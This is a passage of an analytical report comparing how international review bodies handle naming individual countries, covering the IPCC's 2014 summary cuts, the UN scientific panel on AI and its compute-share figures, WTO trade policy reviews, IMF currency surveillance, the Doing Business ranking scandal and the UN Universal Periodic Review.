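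Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the volume's co-chairs, and Jan Minx, who ran its technical support unit, took a position between the two. They argued that the authors had kept the summary consistent with the chapters and scientifically credible. But Edenhofer was not content with how Berlin had gone. In *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, published by PIK, the Potsdam institute where he worked, he warned that the IPCC must find a way to present assessments of climate policy in approved summaries or risk becoming less relevant. He said the underlying difficulty was that facts and values were entangled, and that no change of procedure would remove it.

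Censorship seems too strong a word for the cuts, because the material stayed public in documents with the IPCC's name on them. The income groups were also open to a real objection, since countries move between them. But a dispute over categories doesn't fully explain the cuts, because the ten-country sentence used no income groups and was cut too. A fair argument over categories would normally end with one set of categories or another. In Berlin, a sentence that delegates could not agree on was dropped, so a government that preferred no comparison at all did not have to persuade anyone.

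### A panel whose text governments do not approve

Eleven years later, governments created a scientific panel for AI but gave themselves no power to approve its text. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (Resolution 79/325, 2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three years in a personal capacity. They are to write one summary report a year, and shorter briefs when they see fit, on what existing research shows about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Secretary-General recommends the members after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with at most two from any country. The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and present the report at an annual UN dialogue on AI governance.

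The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel had not yet published anything, so the votes against it can't have been a reaction to a finding. Its members include two Americans and two Chinese scientists. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

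Governments kept some less direct ways to control the panel. They confined it to non-military uses of AI, so it left out autonomous weapons and other military applications. The panel depends partly on voluntary contributions. At a session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's mandate. A government cannot delete a sentence it dislikes, but it can argue for replacing the members or closing the panel.

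### What the AI panel published about countries

The panel published its first findings in July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The members needed broad consensus, but no member had to endorse every point. The report contains two comparisons that name the leading countries.

| Measure, 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
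|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

China has 15% of the computing power in the first row but a third of the models in the second. Its developers may use less computing power per model, or the first row may miss many of its clusters. The second row also counts every model equally, regardless of how much it cost to train.

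The panel fairly readily named countries when reporting a quantity or a success. It credited AI with helping to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and reported that health workers in Rwanda had responded well to a clinical support tool. When it discussed government failings, it mostly grouped countries together. It found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of how to govern it. It also objected that developers set their own risk thresholds without standard tests or outside verification, but it did not assess whether the safeguards in the United States, China or any other state were adequate.

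A box on elections omits names that many readers would know. It describes robocalls that used a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" to discourage people from voting in a primary. These were recognisably the January 2024 calls imitating Joe Biden in New Hampshire. It also mentions faked audio of an opposition politician before a parliamentary election, apparently Slovakia's in 2023. The box names only Romania, in a footnote saying that its Constitutional Court had annulled an election. The panel may have wanted to stay out of ongoing arguments in these countries, and it did note that experts disagreed about the cases. Sparing governments from blame is a less obvious motive, since the countries were the targets.

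In describing the chip industry, the panel similarly placed TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, in "East Asia", which avoids mentioning Taiwan. This may only be a matter of style, since it also placed the Dutch company ASML in "Europe". Either way, scientists writing under a UN title can be cautious without a government delegation insisting on it.

### Where the 75% comes from

For the computing shares, the panel cited *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. They compiled a list of about 500 AI clusters from public evidence, such as company announcements and news reports. For each cluster, they recorded or estimated the number and type of chips. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed gives the cluster's computing power. A country's share is the combined computing power of the clusters on its territory divided by the total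 for the whole list.

The list's main weakness is its low coverage, which Pilz and colleagues estimated at only 10–20% of the performance of the world's AI clusters in March 2025. If coverage was 15%, the American clusters on the list make up about 11% of the world total, and the Chinese ones about 2%. Claiming that the United States has 75% of the world total and China 15% requires assuming that the missing clusters are distributed among countries like the known ones. That is doubtful, because some owners are more secretive than others, and Chinese owners have had reasons to be discreet since the United States began restricting chip exports in 2022.

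The shares also measure where computing power is located, which can differ from who controls it. If a Chinese company rents a cluster in Malaysia, the computing power counts as Malaysian. The data were more than a year old when the panel used them. Pilz and colleagues had found that the performance of leading clusters was doubling about every nine months. At that pace, the leading cluster of July 2026 would be more than three times as powerful as that of March 2025.

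The panel was not always careful about these limits. The main text of the United Nations report refers to the largest known clusters, but a chart caption states that the United States hosts close to 75% of global AI computing capacity. An approval session might have caught this, because delegates looking for reasons to object sometimes find good ones. In Berlin, China questioned the "high confidence" the authors had attached to a figure for cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and they agreed to drop the exact tonnages.

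The list is one piece of evidence for American dominance. The panel also reported that capital spending by the large American cloud companies was about three times that of the rest of the world combined. The United States is very likely well ahead, but neither figure can establish whether its true share is nearer 60% or 80%.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts worked on its second edition, which came out in February 2026, and the UN panel cited it several times. About 30 governments backed it, including those of China and the United Kingdom, and their nominees commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. The United States supported the first edition but declined to support the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*.

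Bengio and colleagues treated countries much as the UN panel did. They compared how widely people use AI in different countries and described policies such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and China's AI Safety Governance Framework. They did not judge whether any government's policy was good enough. They gave more attention to companies when discussing safeguards. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework for frontier models.

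The American government withheld its support from both AI assessments and left the Paris Agreement, although none of the three had graded it or judged its policies inadequate.

### How far approval rules explain the difference

What a panel publishes about countries may depend more on its rules for authorship and approval than on its subject. The table lists the cases.

| Document | Who settles the wording | What it contains about countries |
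|---|---|---|
| IPCC mitigation summary, 2014 | Governments, by consensus, with the authors present | No breakdown of past emissions by region or income group |
| IPCC Technical Summary and chapters, 2014 | The authors | Past emissions by income group |
| UN AI panel's report, 2026 | The 40 members | Figures for named countries, no judgement of their safeguards |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | The writers | Usage by country and named policies, no judgement of their adequacy |

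The IPCC's documents are the best evidence for the explanation. Working from the same research at the same time, the same authors included income groups in both the draft Summary for Policymakers and the Technical Summary. The income groups disappeared from the Summary for Policymakers, whose wording governments had to approve, but stayed in the Technical Summary, so neither the subject nor the authors can account for the difference.

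The rule does not always have this effect. In 2022 governments approved, line by line, an IPCC mitigation summary with a chart of emissions by region, including each region's share of cumulative carbon dioxide since 1850. Eight years earlier they had cut a regional chart, among other material. The approval procedure was essentially the same, but by 2022 the Paris Agreement let every country write its own pledge, so it probably mattered less which group a country belonged to.

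Scientific uncertainty may also matter. In a draft study, *Scientific Consensus and International Climate Cooperation*, Hai (2021) used a dataset of exchanges between states and IPCC scientists and found that governments influence the reports most when the science is uncertain. China's success over the cumulative emissions figure fits this pattern, since China pointed to the large uncertainty in emissions from forests and land use. The ten-country sentence fits the pattern poorly, because fossil fuel emissions are among the better-measured quantities in climate science.

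The subject also matters because it affects what a figure implies for the country concerned. In 2014, a large share of emissions was an argument for that country to cut more. A large share of computing power creates no duty under any treaty, and many governments would like to have such a share. We can't tell whether the US or Chinese government would have struck out the 75% and the 15% if it could have. Both would have a much stronger reason to try if an agreement required inspections in every state above some level of computing power.

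The AI scientists also did not judge states, even though their findings did not need government approval. The Assembly had asked the UN panel for findings that do not prescribe, and no treaty sets a standard by which the panel could have called a country's safeguards inadequate. Independent authors can protect a country's figures from deletion, but if governments want a panel to judge host states' safeguards, they will have to give it that task explicitly and agree on a standard.

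## Trade and monetary reviews that examine the largest economies most closely

Governments have asked two economic organisations to examine every member by name, though they never asked the AI scientists to judge individual states. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of international trade, reviews its members' trade policies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, reviews its members' economic policies more generally. Both give extra attention to the largest economies, including the United States and China.

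### The steps of a Trade Policy Review

Governments began the Trade Policy Review in 1989, under the WTO's predecessor, and made it permanent when they founded the WTO in 1995. By the end of 2016, members had held 452 reviews, covering 153 of the 164 members, according to the WTO's *Trade Policy Reviews* (2017).

A WTO trade policy review takes about nine months, and *Do Trade Flows Respond to Nudges?* (Kuenzel, 2019) describes the steps. The government fills in a questionnaire, and WTO staff visit its capital. The secretariat then writes a detailed report on the country's trade policies, and the government writes its own, which usually states its aims. Other members have four weeks to read both reports and send written questions or concerns. They then meet in Geneva for two days. One or two delegates open with general comments, others comment on the country's policies, and the government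 replies. The chair sums up, but members do not vote on a conclusion. The WTO publishes the reports, minutes and written answers within about six weeks.

This resembles the public questioning under the Paris Agreement, but the secretariat has more freedom than the Paris experts. It writes about a member's policies as well as its reporting, and the government under review does not have to approve the text.

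Under the treaty, a member's share of world trade determines how often it is reviewed. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) lists the current intervals in *Trade monitoring and reviews*. In 2017 members agreed to lengthen each interval by a year from 2019, because the growing membership had overloaded the secretariat. Kuenzel also counted how many members raised concerns at each review, and found that more did so when a large trader was under review.

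| Members, by share of world trade | Interval before 2019 | Interval since 2019 | Average number of members raising concerns, 1989–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest (EU, United States, China, Japan) | 2 years | 3 years | 35 |
| Next 16 | 4 years | 5 years | 26 |
| All others | 6 years | 7 years | 18 |

The least developed countries may wait longer than seven years between reviews. The rule is easy to defend because a country can be reviewed more often without being accused of anything. China moved into the top group in 2006 because it traded more than Canada. An AI agreement could similarly rank host states by computing power.

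### The bar on using reviews as evidence

A WTO member can also bring a complaint against another member to a panel, which decides whether that member has broken the rules. Governments did not want the reviews to supply evidence for these cases, so they wrote into the treaty that the reviews are not meant as a basis for enforcing obligations, settling disputes or imposing new commitments.

WTO dispute panels have avoided relying on trade policy reviews as evidence. In a dispute over Canadian aircraft subsidies, Brazil cited a secretariat report that described a Canadian programme as guaranteeing exports for projects that private banks considered too risky. The panel gave the report no weight and found that Brazil had produced no evidence on the point. Another panel disregarded a secretariat report that Argentina had cited against Chile's system of import charges on food. The WTO's index of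 its case law also records two disputes in which panels used the reviews only for background.

The Paris stocktake has no such protection, and the International Court of Justice used its outcome to help establish the standard that countries' climate pledges (NDCs) must meet. So although the WTO's reviews name individual countries, they may expose those countries to less legal risk than a collective finding can.

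One drawback of this protection is that the secretariat can describe a subsidy at length without saying whether it is legal. The trade economist Chad Bown, whom Kuenzel quotes, complained that the reports avoid provoking disputes or giving litigants anything useful. Still, the reviews seem to cover many of the policies that end in litigation. Kuenzel cites a finding by Arunabha Ghosh that in 53% of WTO disputes, an earlier review had highlighted or analysed the policy at issue. In a quarter of disputes, the complaining country had asked about the matter. Controversial policies would probably attract both questions and disputes anyway, so we can't conclude that the questions led to the disputes.

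### Participation and effects

The average number of members raising concerns at each review grew from 13 in 1995 to 30 in 2015, though the membership also more than doubled over those years. By the end of 2015, only 14 of the 162 members had never raised a concern. Karlas and Parízek (2018), in *Peer-reviewing in the World Trade Organization*, examined the written questions and spoken statements from all 95 reviews held between 2009 and 2014. The European Union and the United States were the most active, but China, Brazil and India were close behind. This suggests that review need not be something rich countries do to poor ones, which is a common complaint in climate talks.

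*The Process Performance of the WTO Trade Policy Review Mechanism* (Karlas and Parízek, 2019) found that discussion in the reviews leaves room for substantial criticism, especially of farm policy, but is too formal and involves too little real exchange between delegates.

The secretariat does not seem to go easy on powerful economies. *The Trade Policy Review Mechanism at 30* (Edwards, 2019) describes a comparison of the secretariat's reports with those that governments wrote about themselves. The secretariat covered shortcomings even in the United States and the European Union. Its 2018 report on the United States, for example, went through the disputes that other countries had filed against recent American trade measures.

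It is harder to establish whether any of this changes policy. Kuenzel tested whether a country exported more to another after raising a concern about that country, controlling for the usual level of trade between the two and for anything that affected either country's trade as a whole in a given year. On average, raising a concern had no detectable effect on exports.

Results varied around this average. Exports were more likely to rise if the complaining country supplied only a small share of the other's imports, so that giving way would be a small concession. They were also more likely to rise if it had often brought formal disputes against the other, and if the concern was about manufactured goods other than chemicals. Concerns about agriculture did not lead to higher exports, although 61% of the countries raising concerns mentioned a farm barrier. The result for past disputes suggests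 that governments take a question more seriously when the country asking it might later sue. If so, some of the pressure in the WTO's reviews comes from the enforcement system, which the treaty keeps separate from them. Trade flows are an imperfect measure, though, because a government could resolve a complaint about unclear rules without importing more.

Edwards found a different effect among pairs of developing countries, where governments were more willing to impose anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties in the years after their own review. These duties are extra charges on imports that a government considers unfairly cheap. Edwards takes this as a sign that an approaching review mildly deters governments from imposing the duties, though it might only delay them.

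The reviews also reach few of the people at home who could use them. Edwards searched for references to China's reviews between 2006 and 2016 and found few in the US Congress or the media. WTO members periodically assess the system, but *The WTO's Trade Policy Review Mechanism* (2014), from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, dismissed these assessments as "much praise and no evidence".

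### The latest reviews of China and the United States

China's ninth review took place in July 2024. The secretariat's report was 173 pages long and the government's was 28. According to the South China Morning Post, the secretariat wrote that China's shift from industry towards services had stopped. Members asked China more than 1,500 questions, and 72 spoke for themselves or for groups. India received about 1,090 questions at its review in July 2026, according to Third World Network.

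The WTO's *Concluding remarks by the Chairperson* praised China for opening more of its manufacturing to foreign investors. The remarks also recorded "considerable scepticism" about whether China fully reports its subsidies, and some members' concern about economic coercion. The chair attributed the criticisms to "some", "several" or "many" members without naming them, but anyone can look them up in the minutes.

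Several members also urged China to stop claiming the special treatment that the WTO allows developing countries. In September 2025 China announced that it would seek no new such treatment in WTO negotiations. The review may have contributed, but the United States had pressed for this for years with much stronger means, including tariffs.

The last American review was in December 2022. More than 60 members commented (AJOT, *Remarks by Ambassador Pagán at the WTO Trade Policy Review Group*), and China alone submitted 312 written questions (Global Times, *China raises 312 questions at the WTO over US' unilateral trade practices*, 2022). Most members were worried about the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. The American delegation said nothing about restoring it, according to Kanth's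 *WTO members call for restoration of Appellate Body at US TPR* (2022). Before the meeting ended, the United States announced new export restrictions on 36 Chinese organisations.

The WTO has scheduled the next American review for 16–18 December 2026, according to *US trade policy review set for December amid key reform debates* (Kanth, 2026). The three-year rule would have put it in 2025. The previous two reviews were in 2018 and 2022, so the United States has gone four years between reviews both times, while China kept to three. A fixed rule makes such delays easy to see but evidently doesn't prevent them.

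The United States still takes part in the WTO's reviews. USTR's *WTO Remarks and Mentions*, a list kept by the American trade office, includes statements at the reviews of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Vietnam in October and November 2026. By then the same government had left the Paris Agreement and voted against the UN's AI panel. It stayed in the only one of the three that names it, which counts against the participation claim, although WTO membership also protects a country's exports, which the other two could not do.

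### The IMF and the Chinese currency

IMF staff visit most member countries every year to examine their economic policies. The Fund calls this an Article IV consultation, after the relevant part of its founding treaty. The staff write a report for discussion by the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments. The Fund publishes a notice of the discussion only if the country consents (IMF, 2007).

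The Fund pairs these consultations with regular reports on the world economy, so it can identify a shared problem and give each country different advice about it. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the shared problem was that some countries had very large trade deficits and others very large surpluses. According to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, the Fund's recommendations included that the United States reduce its budget deficit, that China let its currency move more freely, and that the euro area carry out structural reforms. The Paris stocktake can also identify a shared problem, but its rules do not allow it to give countries individual advice.

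China's currency, the renminbi, was the most contentious case. A government that holds its currency down makes its exports cheaper, at the expense of competitors abroad. In June 2005, IMF staff advised China to move early to a more flexible exchange rate, and China made a limited move the following month. In 2006, they wrote that the currency appeared undervalued, and more so than the year before. China disliked the advice but continued the consultations.

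The Fund's evaluators nonetheless found that its work on exchange rates between 1999 and 2005 was "not as effective as it needed to be", as Stedman (2017) recalls in *IMF Exchange Rate Policy Advice*. Too many of its assessments were unclear, and some members felt that the Fund treated countries unequally.

The IMF's founding treaty already prohibited manipulating an exchange rate to gain an unfair advantage, and on 15 June 2007 the Executive Board adopted a decision setting out what that meant. Staff would have to establish that a government's policies were aimed at the exchange rate and had actually affected it. They would also have to show that the government intended to increase its net exports by keeping its currency undervalued, in a state of "fundamental misalignment".

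A currency is fundamentally misaligned, roughly, if its exchange rate is far from the level that would give the country a normal balance of payments. Economists have to estimate both the normal balance and the exchange rate that would produce it, and their estimates often differ. The board therefore told staff to apply the label only to a significant misalignment and to give the country the benefit of any reasonable doubt. A finding of manipulation also required proof of the government's purpose.

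These safeguards did not satisfy China. Its director was the most vocal opponent of the final text, and its central bank publicly rejected the new framework, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Heated exchanges over exchange rates* (2007). Iran and Egypt also had reservations. China had reason to think the rules were aimed at it, because members of Congress were proposing to punish it for an undervalued currency. The US Treasury opposed that legislation, and Treasury official Mark Sobel argued that there was no reliable way to measure undervaluation precisely. Bretton Woods Project's *IMF surveillance role fundamentally misaligned* (2007) notes that developing countries had been making the same objection to the Fund.

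City AM's *IMF to begin discussions on its delayed review of China's economy* reports that China had blocked the review since 2007, and that the board was to discuss it on 8 July 2009, after the Fund had revised its rules. The revised guidance no longer required staff to use terms such as "fundamental misalignment". The Fund therefore had no completed consultation with one of the world's largest economies for about two years, a period that included the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

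The dispute supports a narrow version of the participation claim. In 2006 China accepted a judgement that named it, when staff called its currency undervalued in ordinary prose. It stopped cooperating when the same opinion might become a formal label, which would have been one step short of a breach of the treaty and useful to China's critics in Congress. The Fund got its consultation back by giving up the label, and lost little, because its staff went on calling the renminbi undervalued until 2015, when they concluded that it no longer was.

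The board replaced the 2007 decision in 2012. The Fund also began an annual External Sector Report, which assesses the exchange rates and external balances of the major economies together. Assessing them together makes the country findings more consistent. Because one country's surplus has to be matched by deficits elsewhere, staff who conclude that Germany's surplus is too large must also conclude that some other countries' deficits are. Stedman found the new approach much better, but directors still questioned the models and how staff reached their final judgements, and doubts about equal treatment persisted.

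### Choosing countries by formula

In 2011 the G20 tried to use economic indicators to select countries for closer study. At a meeting in Paris that February, finance ministers chose public debt and deficits, private saving and debt, and the balance of trade and other payments with the rest of the world. China objected to using exchange rates and currency reserves, and the ministers left them off the list, although they agreed to take exchange rate policy into account.

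In April the ministers agreed on guidelines for deciding when an imbalance was large enough to investigate. They would compare each country's figures with the results of an economic model, the country's own past, countries at a similar stage of development, and the G20 as a whole. A country that stood out on at least two comparisons would get an in-depth study. The ministers set a stricter test for members with more than 5% of the group's output, because their imbalances do more harm to others.

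The formula selected seven countries: China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. IMF staff wrote a study of each for the Cannes summit that November. No government could easily complain of being singled out, since all had agreed to the method and several rivals were on the same list. But the ministers could guess in advance which countries each indicator would flag, so they had much of the argument over the indicators instead of the findings. The guidelines were explicitly not targets, and a country that ignored its study faced no consequences.

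The IMF went further in its reviews of banks and financial markets. Since 1999 it had run a programme with the World Bank to assess the stability of countries' financial systems. Participation was voluntary, and the United States had not completed an assessment before the 2008 crisis, which began there. In September 2010 the IMF's board made an assessment every five years mandatory for 25 jurisdictions with systemically important financial sectors.

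The board chose them by the size of their financial sectors and their links with those of other countries. The list therefore included Luxembourg, Singapore and Hong Kong, which have small populations but much cross-border finance, alongside the United States and China. The board extended it to 29 jurisdictions in 2013 and 47 in 2021, and put some of the newer ones on a ten-year cycle. Governments must undergo the assessment but can refuse to publish the report. That may be partly why members accepted the obligation, along with the recent memory of a crisis that had spread from one country's banks to those of other countries.

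### The Doing Business ranking

None of these reviews gives a country an overall score. The World Bank gave one in its annual *Doing Business* report, launched in 2003. Bank staff examined how easily a small or medium-sized company could start up, get a building permit, borrow money or pay its taxes. They relied on each country's laws and on questionnaires that local lawyers and accountants filled in. They then combined the results into one score and ranked the countries by it. By 2019 the ranking covered 190 economies.

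Governments gave the World Bank's Doing Business report much more attention than most international reports. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, set a goal of reaching the top 50 in its ranking, and the country rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of the reforms behind such climbs were real, but a government could also concentrate on whatever the Bank measured, which for India meant conditions in Delhi and Mumbai. In 2013 an independent panel recommended that the Bank keep the data and drop the overall ranking, but the Bank kept both.

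In October 2017, just before publication, a draft of the next report showed China falling from 78th to 85th. The Bank's leaders were then asking member governments for more capital and needed China's support. Senior Chinese officials had complained to them that the ranking did not reflect the country's reforms. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank's board later asked to investigate, found that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had asked staff how China's score might be raised and had them test the effect of including Hong Kong's data. It also found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and an adviser had pressed for specific changes. Staff revised China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and the published report ranked China 78th, the same as the year before.

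The Bank released the investigation's findings in September 2021 and ended the ranking the same day. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the edition published in 2019. Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, rejected the findings about her. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role.

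The investigators' account suggests that a powerful member can influence the body that scores it without any formal right to change the text. China had no veto over the report, and the investigators did not find that its officials had dictated the changes. The Bank's own managers made the changes because they had something to lose if China was displeased. A secretariat that depends on large members for money could face the same temptation, even if its rules make it formally independent.

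A single ranking made interference more tempting, because small changes to a few inputs were enough to restore seven places and everyone involved could see exactly how much improvement they needed. But the numerical scores also made the interference easier to prove, since staff could recalculate them after colleagues reported the problem in 2020. If managers at the WTO or the IMF softened a paragraph to please a large member, outsiders would find it much harder to detect.

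The World Bank published the first edition of a successor, *Business Ready*, in October 2024. It scores countries separately on each topic and gives no overall ranking.

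## The UN human rights review, in which states judge each other by name

In the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights, governments criticize each other, whereas the WTO's trade policy reviews rest mainly on a report by its secretariat. The UN review covers all 193 UN members. Every few years, other governments tell each member what it should change, and the UN publishes each recommendation beside the name of the country that made it.

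### Why the UN began reviewing everyone

The 53-member UN Commission on Human Rights criticised countries by passing resolutions about them. A country with enough support on the Commission could avoid such resolutions. China, for instance, repeatedly won procedural votes that stopped the Commission from considering resolutions on its record. Governments with poor records also had good reason to seek a seat, and in 2003 the Commission elected Libya as its chair. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) quotes Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, as saying in 2005 that states were joining "to protect themselves against criticism or to criticize others".

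Annan thought a review of every country by its peers would be less selective. In 2006 the General Assembly replaced the Commission with a Human Rights Council of 47 states and told it to carry out such a review. The United States voted against the resolution. Besides reviewing every country, the Council can still pass resolutions about countries it chooses and appoint investigators to examine them. It also has a standing agenda item on Israel and the Palestinian territories, but none on any other country.

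### How a review works

The UN drew lots to decide the order in which countries are reviewed, and a full round takes about four and a half years. The first round began in 2008 and the fourth in November 2022, according to *UPR good practices 2022* (2023) by UPR Info, a Geneva non-profit that tracks the reviews.

Delegates work from three documents. The government under review writes the first, a report on its own record. The UN's human rights office prepares the other two, one compiling the findings of UN committees and experts and the other summarising submissions from campaigners and other outsiders. Delegates therefore have plenty of material that the government under review did not write.

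In the three-and-a-half-hour session, the government has 70 minutes to present its report and reply, and the other states share the remaining 140. Any UN member may speak, including those without a seat on the Council. France received recommendations from 125 states in 2023, so each speaker had little more than a minute. Three states, also drawn by lot, then compile a report listing every recommendation. The Council does not endorse the recommendations, which remain the opinions of the states that made them.

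The government must say which recommendations it accepts and which it "notes", the UN's term for declining them. It can set out its answers in an addendum before the Council adopts the outcome, three to four months after the session (Magazzeni 2026). Geneva Centre's *Universal Periodic Review Outcomes* (2023) reports that France accepted 274 of the 355 recommendations it received, noted 47 and accepted 34 in part. The French ambassador said that some of the recommendations France had not fully accepted were already in force, and that others faced legal or constitutional obstacles.

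States make very different kinds of recommendations. At China's review in November 2018, developing countries encouraged it to share its experience of reducing poverty, and China readily agreed. The United States recommended that China abolish arbitrary detention, including the internment camps in Xinjiang, and release the people held there. China refused. It accepted 284 of the 346 recommendations it received, but that total counts a request for advice and a demand to close the camps as one recommendation each.

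### Attendance, 2008 to 2026

Every UN member went through each of the first three rounds. Israel came closest to missing one. It cut off contact with the Council in 2012, after the Council ordered an inquiry into Israeli settlements, and did not appear for its review in January 2013. The Council urged it to return and set a new date, and Israel attended that October. In December the group of Western states in Geneva admitted Israel, as its diplomats had long wanted, so bargaining may have contributed to Israel's return.

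The United States attended its reviews in 2010, 2015 and 2020, even though President Trump had already withdrawn the country from the Council before the 2020 review. It stopped contributing to other countries' reviews on the day of Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, according to *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System*, a report by the conservative advocacy group C-Fam. It never submitted its own report, due on 4 August. It announced a boycott that month and did not attend its review on 7 November.

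According to Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025), the Council adopted a decision that day on American "non-cooperation", urging the United States to return and moving the review to November 2026, or sooner if possible. When the United States stayed away again on 10 November 2026, the Council postponed the review to January 2027 without a vote. According to paNOW's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026), the State Department had said beforehand that it gave the Council "no credibility", accusing it of anti-American rhetoric and of failing to condemn the worst violators.

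The Council does not review an absent country, so the United States has received no recommendations in this round. But the expert committees that monitor the UN human rights treaties can examine a country that has sent them no report. In *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026), the International Service for Human Rights, a campaign group, asked the Council to place the United States under tighter scrutiny. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies want the UN's human rights chief to present an update on the country early in 2027.

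The United States was still criticised by name when it stayed away. At the 2025 session, China's representative accused it of a "lack of respect" for the review, and Cuba's said the United States was afraid of the result, according to NDTV's *US fails to appear for its mandatory UN human rights review*. A year later, China's state news agency, Xinhua, publicised the American "empty seat" in *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026). But these complaints were about attendance, and are much easier to dismiss than 300 recommendations about prisons, policing and deportations.

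Nicaragua's non-cooperation has been less conspicuous. It attended its review session in November 2024 but stayed away when the Council was due to adopt the outcome. The Council has postponed the adoption three times, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups.

### Naming every country in turn

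This record is hard to reconcile with a broad version of the participation claim. For 17 years nearly every government, including some very repressive ones, turned up to be criticized by name for its conduct. The parties to the Paris Agreement barred their stocktake from focusing on any country, yet many of the same governments sent ministers to Geneva for a review devoted entirely to individual countries.

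Reviewing every state in turn probably helped attendance. A government that knows its neighbours and rivals will face the same questions can attend without admitting that its record is unusually bad. But the review is also mild. It issues no grade, the Council reaches no judgement of its own, and each government chooses which recommendations to accept. The UN introduced all of these features together, so the attendance record doesn't show how much was due to reviewing every state and how much to the mildness of the review.

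The three absences give some further support to universality. Israel left over an inquiry that the Council had directed at it alone. Nicaragua withdrew from the Council in February 2025, just after the Council's investigators for that country published a report. The United States complained of bias against itself and Israel. Each government objected mainly to the Council's choice of targets, and the universal review suffered because the same body runs it. Three cases are too few to prove this, and a government may find bias a more respectable reason to give than fear of criticism. Still, the cases give anyone designing a universal review a reason to keep it separate from a body that also condemns states selectively.

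The American boycott resembles the country's departure from Paris, in that the review had hardly changed between Trump's first term and his second. The boycott could do more damage than Israel's did. Eric Tistounet, the Council's first secretary, told the Associated Press that the leading power's absence could affect the credibility of the whole system. The Council must decide by its session in early 2027 when the fifth round will start. By then, other governments that dislike the review will know what happens to a state that skips it twice.

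### Who criticises whom

Since governments write the recommendations, they can use them to help friends and embarrass rivals. Terman and Voeten tested this using 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions, between 2008 and 2014. Researchers at UPR Info had labelled each one by topic and requested action. Terman and Voeten sorted the actions into three levels of severity and found that governments were much less willing to accept the demanding ones.

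| What the recommendation asks for | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Little or nothing, such as sharing good practice | 96% |
| General effort, such as engaging with a problem | 84% |
| A specific change in behaviour | 56% |

They measured political closeness by how similarly two countries voted in the UN General Assembly, and also recorded military alliances, arms sales and aid. They first examined, for pairs of countries, whether one spoke at the other's review and how severe its comments were. They then examined whether the government under review accepted each recommendation, comparing recommendations on the same broad topic and at the same level of severity. Both analyses accounted for the possibility that some governments criticise everyone harshly or accept most recommendations. The table gives the main results, all of which take political closeness into account.

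| Tie between the critic and the country under review | Severity, on a scale of 1 to 3 | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation closer in UN voting | 0.13 lower | 6 percentage points higher |
| Military allies | 0.04 lower | No clear difference |
| Critic supplies the country with arms | No clear difference | 5 percentage points higher |

Governments were gentler when reviewing friendly states, though the difference was fairly small, and they were more likely to take part in those states' reviews. Donors went easier on countries that received a large share of their aid, but it was unclear whether those countries accepted donors' criticism more readily. Governments also listened more to critics with better human rights records than their own.

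Whether a state accepts a recommendation depends more on the recommendation's content than on which state made it. Recommendations that demanded a specific change were 28 percentage points less likely to be accepted than those that asked for almost nothing. Compared with the baseline, recommendations about women, children and trafficking were about 10 points more likely to be accepted, and those about migration were about 6 points less likely.

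Using data from the same reviews, Terman and Byun (2021) found in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* that governments tend to confront rivals over sensitive issues and raise safer ones with friends. Sensitive issues are those that threaten a regime's power and legitimacy. A government can therefore favour an ally without saying anything false or especially kind, by using its brief speaking time to discuss schools and leaving out political prisoners.

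### Praise between friends

Critics of the review say friendly governments use it to praise each other. Tunisia's review in 2008, when the country was a police state, is a good example. Of the 64 governments that spoke, more than 50 congratulated it. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy. France, another donor and the former colonial power, avoided the subjects of torture and freedom of expression. Speaking time is limited, so a government that recruits enough friendly speakers also leaves less time for others.

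Terman and Voeten reply that friends do criticise one another, and that governments accept this criticism more often than any other kind. They counted 1,454 demands for specific change that came from a military ally, about 9% of all such demands. When only demands for specific change are counted, the advantage of political closeness grows from 6 points to 8. They argue that a government can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostile and might look weak if it gave in. A friend's criticism is harder to ignore, they say, because the friend has risked a useful relationship to make it.

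Some evidence also suggests that governments are not simply exchanging favours. If they were trading leniency, one would expect them to be gentler in years when they were due for review themselves. They spoke at more of the other reviews in those years, perhaps to be seen taking part, but were no gentler than usual.

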